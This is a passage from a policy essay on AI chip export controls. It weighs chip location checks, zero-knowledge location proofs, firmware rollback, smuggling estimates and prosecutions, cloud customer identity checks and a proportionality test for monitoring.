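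Alternatively, the chip could hide its distance by waiting before it replies. For a landmark near Kuala Lumpur, the cutoff for ruling out China is a reply time of just under 19 milliseconds. A chip close to the landmark might be able to reply in two milliseconds, and one several hundred kilometers away in ten. If both wait until 18 milliseconds have passed, the replies show only that each chip is within 1,800 kilometers of the landmark.

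Without such a delay, the verifier can make the result more precise just by adding landmarks. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on rented chips that located an Nvidia B200 to within 79 kilometers because many landmarks were nearby. The test located an older V100, which had fewer landmarks around it, only to within 298 kilometers. Both results are precise enough for many export checks, and 79 kilometers is far more precise than needed to show that a chip in Kuala Lumpur is not in China.

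The test needed no special access to the machines, and it recognized each chip by its physical quirks instead of a secret key. But the method isn't tamper-proof. It works best when owners cooperate, but export officials most want to check smugglers.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you could prove to a color-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball are different colors. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You then say whether your friend swapped them. If the balls looked the same to you, you would have about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

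Girish, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Private Proofs of When and Where*, apply this idea to location, and give a GPU in an American data center as one possible use. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Verifiers at several places send timed challenges that cover every location the device might be in.
2. The device sends encrypted replies timed so that it appears to be at all of those locations at once. It can answer correctly only for its real location, and the other replies are dummies.
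3. The device also commits to its encryption key, which means it locks in the key without showing it and can't change it later.
4. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the locked-in replies contain a correct answer for somewhere inside the permitted region.

The verifiers never learn which reply was real. This is a mathematical result, not a working product. With ordinary signals, cooperating cheats can always fake a location by putting a device near each verifier and coordinating the replies. Ruling this out requires quantum signals, tamper-resistant hardware or an assumption that the cheat is working alone. The privacy guarantee that Girish and colleagues proved also assumes that the verifiers follow the protocol, even if they try to learn more than they should, so it does not cover a government that deliberately breaks the protocol.

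Similar methods could prove facts about a workload. A secure processor on the chip could count a customer's operations and sign a statement that a job used fewer than 10²⁶, without revealing the code or data. This is called attestation, and the verifier has to trust the processor and its secret key. A zero-knowledge proof would require less trust in the hardware, but with known methods, proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it, which is a serious obstacle for frontier training runs. Neither approach can certify that a model is harmless unless someone first defines "harmless" in terms a machine can measure.

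*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* predicts that stronger physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than current chips allow. But a secure processor that owners can't tamper with is also a good tool for controlling those owners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that if such hardware were secure enough, authorities could enforce their rules remotely on the chip itself and wouldn't need location checks. An owner who accepted the processor to protect their privacy would have to trust that nobody would later use it for remote enforcement.

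### Whether an update could remove the limit

If manufacturers add location checks through a firmware update, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes, a later update could remove the privacy limit. It could stop the chip from waiting before it replies, or make it report its measured distance instead of "inside". A government would only need to persuade or order the manufacturer to sign one new version. The chip would look the same, so most owners wouldn't notice the change unless independent experts could read the code and confirm which version the chips were running.

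A privacy limit that holds protects the owner's secrets, but a regulator may still be able to disable the chip or otherwise "take policy actions based on a chip's location", a use of location data that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes.

An owner who distrusted an update might reinstall the earlier version. Rollback protection prevents this, mainly so that attackers can't bring back old bugs. Nvidia's H100 appears to have it, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the current version is probably too weak for verifying a treaty and that new chips could be necessary. Stronger protection would stop smugglers from restoring firmware that sends false reports, but it would also stop honest owners from restoring firmware that kept their location private.

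Manufacturers could build the limit into the chip's circuits, where no update could change it, but then they couldn't fix its mistakes either. They could instead design chips to accept a change to the location feature only with a second signature from the owner or an independent body. A smuggler would refuse to sign, so export officials would probably prefer an independent body. A simpler safeguard is to let owners start each check themselves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that BIS could periodically ask them to do this, and they would then notice if the requests became more frequent.

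### From most to least durable

Limits last longest when many people must cooperate to remove them. Limits that one agency or company can change alone are weaker, and a fixed threshold is weakest because it can fail even if no one changes it. This ranking is a judgment based on a few cases, and the rows near the middle could reasonably be ordered differently.

| Rank | Limit | What would undo it | Would the public notice? |
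|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records never collected or already destroyed | Nothing can recover them; new collection would need new rules or secret action | Usually, if the rules are public |
| 2 | Records spread among providers, with searches only by incident | A law or rule forcing many companies to change their systems | Very likely |
| 3 | Statutory ban with a spending ban and regular audits | Repeal, or secret violation | Repeal, yes; a violation, perhaps at the next audit |
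| 4 | Expiry date that also covers the records | A vote to renew | Yes, unless it is buried in a larger bill |
| 5 | Court order for records the state already holds | Officials searching without one | Often years later |
| 6 | Single list held by a third party | One order or a change in its contract | Only if the third party can speak publicly |
| 7 | Privacy limit in updatable firmware | One signed update | Only if experts can inspect the code |
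| 8 | Fixed threshold | An agency rule, or simply cheaper chips | A new rule, yes; drift, hardly at all |

A permanent circuit could rank near the top if someone showed that it worked and that nobody could get around it. Thresholds rank low but are still necessary, because they exempt most people from the start. Congress could make a threshold more durable by writing a cost test into the statute and giving the whole measure an expiry date, so that lawmakers would have to review the threshold before renewing the measure.

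## Whether the benefits justify the intrusion

A measure can stay within its limits and still cost people more privacy than it is worth. Courts in Germany, Canada, the European Union and many other places decide such cases with a proportionality test, which has four steps:

1. The measure must have a legitimate aim.
2. It must help to achieve that aim.
3. There must be no less intrusive way to achieve it equally well.
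4. The benefit must be in fair balance with the harm to people's rights.

A measure has to pass all four. American courts don't use the test under that name, although strict scrutiny covers similar ground.

In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice used the test to strike down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's contacts and locations for six months to two years. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help, but they objected that the directive covered people with no connection to any crime and did little to limit who could see the records. In 2020 the same court let countries require basic identity records on all users, because a name and address alone reveal little about someone's life. By that reasoning, a list of cloud customers is easier to justify than years of access logs.

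### How many chips reach China

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says an estimated 140,000 advanced chips were diverted to China in 2024, and gives no range. The figure comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report gives 140,000 as the middle of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

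Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist produced that range by running a simulation many times, each time with random values for everything they were unsure of, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They based the inputs on known cases when possible. They also found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they call this data "patchy and likely unreliable".

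Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains how the institute reached its later estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first takes the number of chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing and scales it up to account for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each might sell.

The alleged cases alone come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimated total depends heavily on what share of all smuggling they represent. The total is about 375,000 if they represent 80 percent and 3 million if they represent 10 percent. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI also took much of its dealer calculation from Grunewald and Fist, so the similarity between the two estimates is weaker confirmation than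 it looks.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. One is a federal prosecution, and the other is a Bloomberg report that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the other roughly 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China.

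The prosecution concerns servers made by a company widely believed to be Super Micro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of the company's co-founders and two other men. The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers on the men's instructions and sent many on to China. Prosecutors give a figure for only one short period in 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth reached China.

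One of the three, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The manufacturer is not a defendant.

An FBI investigation led to the arrest of a California computer dealer a week before Sun's plea. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), the US Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that the dealer's company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms in ten months. He has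 not yet stood trial.

Large-scale chip smuggling is real, though its size is uncertain, and enforcing an export law is a legitimate aim. It is less clear how much weight that aim deserves, because the United States also licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticizes "mixed signals" about what Washington is trying to accomplish. Officials can answer that licensed buyers, unlike smugglers, accept conditions, but the government's approval of some H200 sales makes it harder to call every smuggled H200 a grave danger.

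### Whether location checks would catch smugglers

No government has run location checks on a large scale, so the evidence consists of expert judgment, small demonstrations and estimates of what the checks might have done in past cases. CSET's researchers expect the checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates pings as highly effective and "not invasive", on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive, and checks of shipping papers as low in effectiveness. Grunewald co-wrote both that paper and the 140,000 estimate, so much of the case for the problem and the remedy comes from a small group of researchers.

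The Super Micro case shows how a ping could improve on physical inspection. Prosecutors allege that the men set out thousands of nonworking dummy servers to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors. Security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto some of the dummies before a Commerce Department inspection. A dummy can pass a visual check, but it can't answer a ping because it has no secret key to sign the reply.

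But the servers were supposedly stored in a warehouse, and a ping works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network. The buyer could have explained the lack of a response by saying the machines were still in their boxes. To prevent this, a rule would have to set a deadline for bringing chips online.

Location checks also miss Chinese users who never move the chips to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States that obtained advanced chips. Some of these companies later leased or sold the chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

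Someone also has to follow up on failed checks. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls. The White House has asked for $450 million for the whole agency in 2027, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says even this would probably not be enough.

The benefit could be large if the checks work. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had acquired computing power equal to about 1.2 million H100 chips legally or from its own factories. If location checks had halved smuggling, China would have had about 18 percent less computing power on the middle estimate of smuggling, 10 percent less on the lowest and 29 percent less on the highest. These are upper limits, because some buyers would have rented chips abroad or bought Chinese ones instead.

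### What identity checks catch

Banks have verified their customers for decades, with discouraging results. In *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that the worldwide campaign against money laundering affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. He also found that companies spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as the authorities recover. The UN's drugs and crime office suggested in 2011 that governments seize or freeze about 0.2 percent of laundered money, and Europol later found that EU countries confiscated about 1.1 percent of criminal proceeds.

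These figures are a poor measure of how well identity checks work. Nobody knows how much criminal money there is, so the percentages are rough. They also reflect a whole system of reports, investigations and court cases, and checks on new customers are only one part of it. And they count only the money that governments confiscate, so they would miss a criminal who gave up because opening an account was too difficult. A cloud provider's check similarly succeeds when it turns away a banned company, even if nothing is confiscated.

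For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the checks more directly. They posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms across 182 countries whose business is setting up companies for clients. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. International standards already called for such checks, so having a rule doesn't guarantee that firms will apply it. The experiment didn't show how well the firms that asked for proper identification could spot a false identity.

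Shell companies are a problem for cloud providers because they can have valid papers and still act for someone else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests searching corporate filings for hidden links to banned companies, and gives enhanced customer checks a medium rating. It recommends these checks for screening buyers before a sale, not for monitoring customers afterward.

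Voci, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the Commerce Department's 2024 identity program would do little against abuse of cloud services because it depended on hackers telling the truth about who and where they were. State-backed hackers also often steal a real customer's login, which would let them pass as that verified customer. He wanted providers to concentrate on detecting abuse instead. The Chamber had a financial interest in opposing the program, since its members would have had to pay for the checks, but his point about stolen logins holds regardless. Voci offered no measurement of how many hackers the checks would stop, and Commerce had none either.

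The number of honest customers matters as much as the quality of the check. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 are hackers, and a check flags half of the hackers and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 50 hackers and about 10,000 honest people, so only one flag in 200 would be right. If the same check covered 1,000 very large customers, ten of which were fronts for banned companies, it would flag five fronts and about ten honest companies. One flag in three would be right, and a few investigators could look into every flag. These numbers are invented, but any check that flags some honest customers by mistake would be right less often among small customers than among very large ones, as long as the people it is looking for are rarer among small customers.

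### Less intrusive ways

| Alternative | What it reveals | About whom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of chip sales and resales | Buyer, seller and quantity | Companies that own chips | Sellers can file false papers |
| On-site audits | Serial numbers, photographs, building layout | Data centers and their staff | Expensive; dummies can fool inspectors |
| Random return requests | Whether the owner still has a particular chip | Companies that own chips | Needs a registry; nobody has tried it |
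| Rewards for informants | Evidence of a suspected violation | Mostly suspects | Works only if an insider comes forward |
| Disclosure by AI developers | Safety plans and serious incidents | The largest developers | Hidden developers won't comply |

CNAS thinks BIS could already require notices of sales under its existing powers. These notices would not reveal who rents the chips, but they could be falsified. The Super Micro and California indictments both describe false documents, so notices would work best alongside some physical check.

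IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that BIS approve private auditors, and estimates, with high uncertainty, that only six to 14 officials could run the program. The audits would be more intrusive than pinging a chip, because the company would hand over floor plans and the names of the staff who meet the inspectors.

Random return requests are the most interesting alternative. BIS would pick a few chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or similar office. A chip's working memory empties when it loses power, so officials would not receive a customer's data. The chance of picking at least one missing chip is:

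**chance = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ**

If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really were missing, or 37 percent, requesting five chips at random would have had a 90 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If a company had diverted only 5 percent of its chips, reaching the same chance would take 45 requests. Sampling is therefore a serious alternative to putting new firmware on every chip, at least for finding large diversions, although it still requires a list of owners.

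Relying on informants would intrude even less on honest companies' privacy. CNAS suggests copying the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward program, which has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011.

The main alternative for addressing dangerous AI development is to regulate developers directly. California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted in 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. The law gives officials more useful information about safety than a cloud provider could, and it requires nothing from other cloud customers. But it would not expose a developer that hides its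 training runs, which is the strongest reason for also verifying very large cloud customers.

Monitoring chips is sometimes less restrictive than banning their export. CNAS (2024) observes that officials can't reliably tell who holds a chip after export, so they restrict whole countries regardless of the buyer or the chip's intended use. A harmless company in a restricted country might prefer a location check to a ban. This argument holds only if the government relaxes the ban in return.

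### Does a small chance of catastrophe settle it?

Supporters of monitoring can argue that a catastrophe would be so bad that even a small chance of preventing it outweighs a modest loss of privacy. In an extreme version of this reasoning, Bostrom calculated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that cutting the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, because so many people might live in the future. He was not writing about cloud customers, but by his numbers an identity check would be justified even if it reduced the risk of extinction only minutely.

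If a tiny reduction in the chance of existential catastrophe is enough to justify monitoring, it would also justify almost anything else, including searching every home because one might contain a dangerous laboratory. The same calculation can also justify opposite policies. Bostrom counts the permanent destruction of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, and a lasting worldwide tyranny could cause that. If monitoring raised the chance of such a tyranny by one millionth of a percentage point, the calculation would also count heavily against monitoring, and nobody can measure chances that small.

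A more careful version of the argument uses chances that people can at least discuss:

**benefit = chance of an attempt × chance of exposing it × chance of stopping it in time × harm**

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone will use rented chips in the next decade to train a model that kills a million people. If customer verification would expose 20 percent of such attempts, and officials would stop half of those, the expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives. That would justify a lot of paperwork for large companies. But if verification exposed only 0.1 percent of attempts, the expected benefit would fall to five lives. Supporters therefore have to give some reason to expect verification to work, in addition to showing that the harm would be large.

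Whether the intrusion is justified also depends on what each extra check adds. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so verifying only the largest customers could expose nearly all the attempts on rented hardware that verification can detect. Extending the check to someone with a $5 website might help police trace a hacker, which is a worthwhile aim, but it would do almost nothing more to prevent a catastrophe. This would change if small amounts of computing became enough to cause one.

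### The test applied to four measures

| Measure | Legitimate aim | Does it help? | Is there a less intrusive way? | Fair balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | Yes: enforcing export controls | Probably, for installed chips, if investigators follow up | Perhaps random returns, for large diversions | Good if the result is only "inside" or "outside"; worse with a detailed central record |
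| Verification of very large customers | Yes: export controls and early warning of dangerous training | Plausibly, though hidden ownership will defeat some checks | Not for developers that hide | Good: few customers, mostly companies |
| Verification of all cloud customers | Yes: tracing hackers | Weak evidence; stolen logins defeat it | Yes: targeted investigations and a size threshold | Poor: files on everyone for an unproven benefit |
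| Workload monitoring | Yes: finding dangerous training or use | It can help show that training is under way, but not reliably whether it is dangerous | Often: size limits, developer disclosure and investigation of suspects | Poor as a routine measure; better for a specific suspect or if content stays hidden |

The Center for AI Safety argues that location checks are a small intrusion because confirming that a chip is within 50 miles of a given place reveals less than the data operators already collect, such as each GPU's power use. The check does reveal less, but operators choose to collect that data about their own machines, whereas a government would impose the location check.

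The rating for verifying all customers could change with better evidence, and a large cloud provider could collect some without a new law. It could verify a random half of its new customers for a year and compare how often servers rented by each half were used in attacks. Hackers who failed the check might open another account and be assigned to the unchecked half, or go to a competitor, so the provider would also need to track whether attacks fell overall. The Commerce Department proposed identity checks for the whole industry without such a trial.
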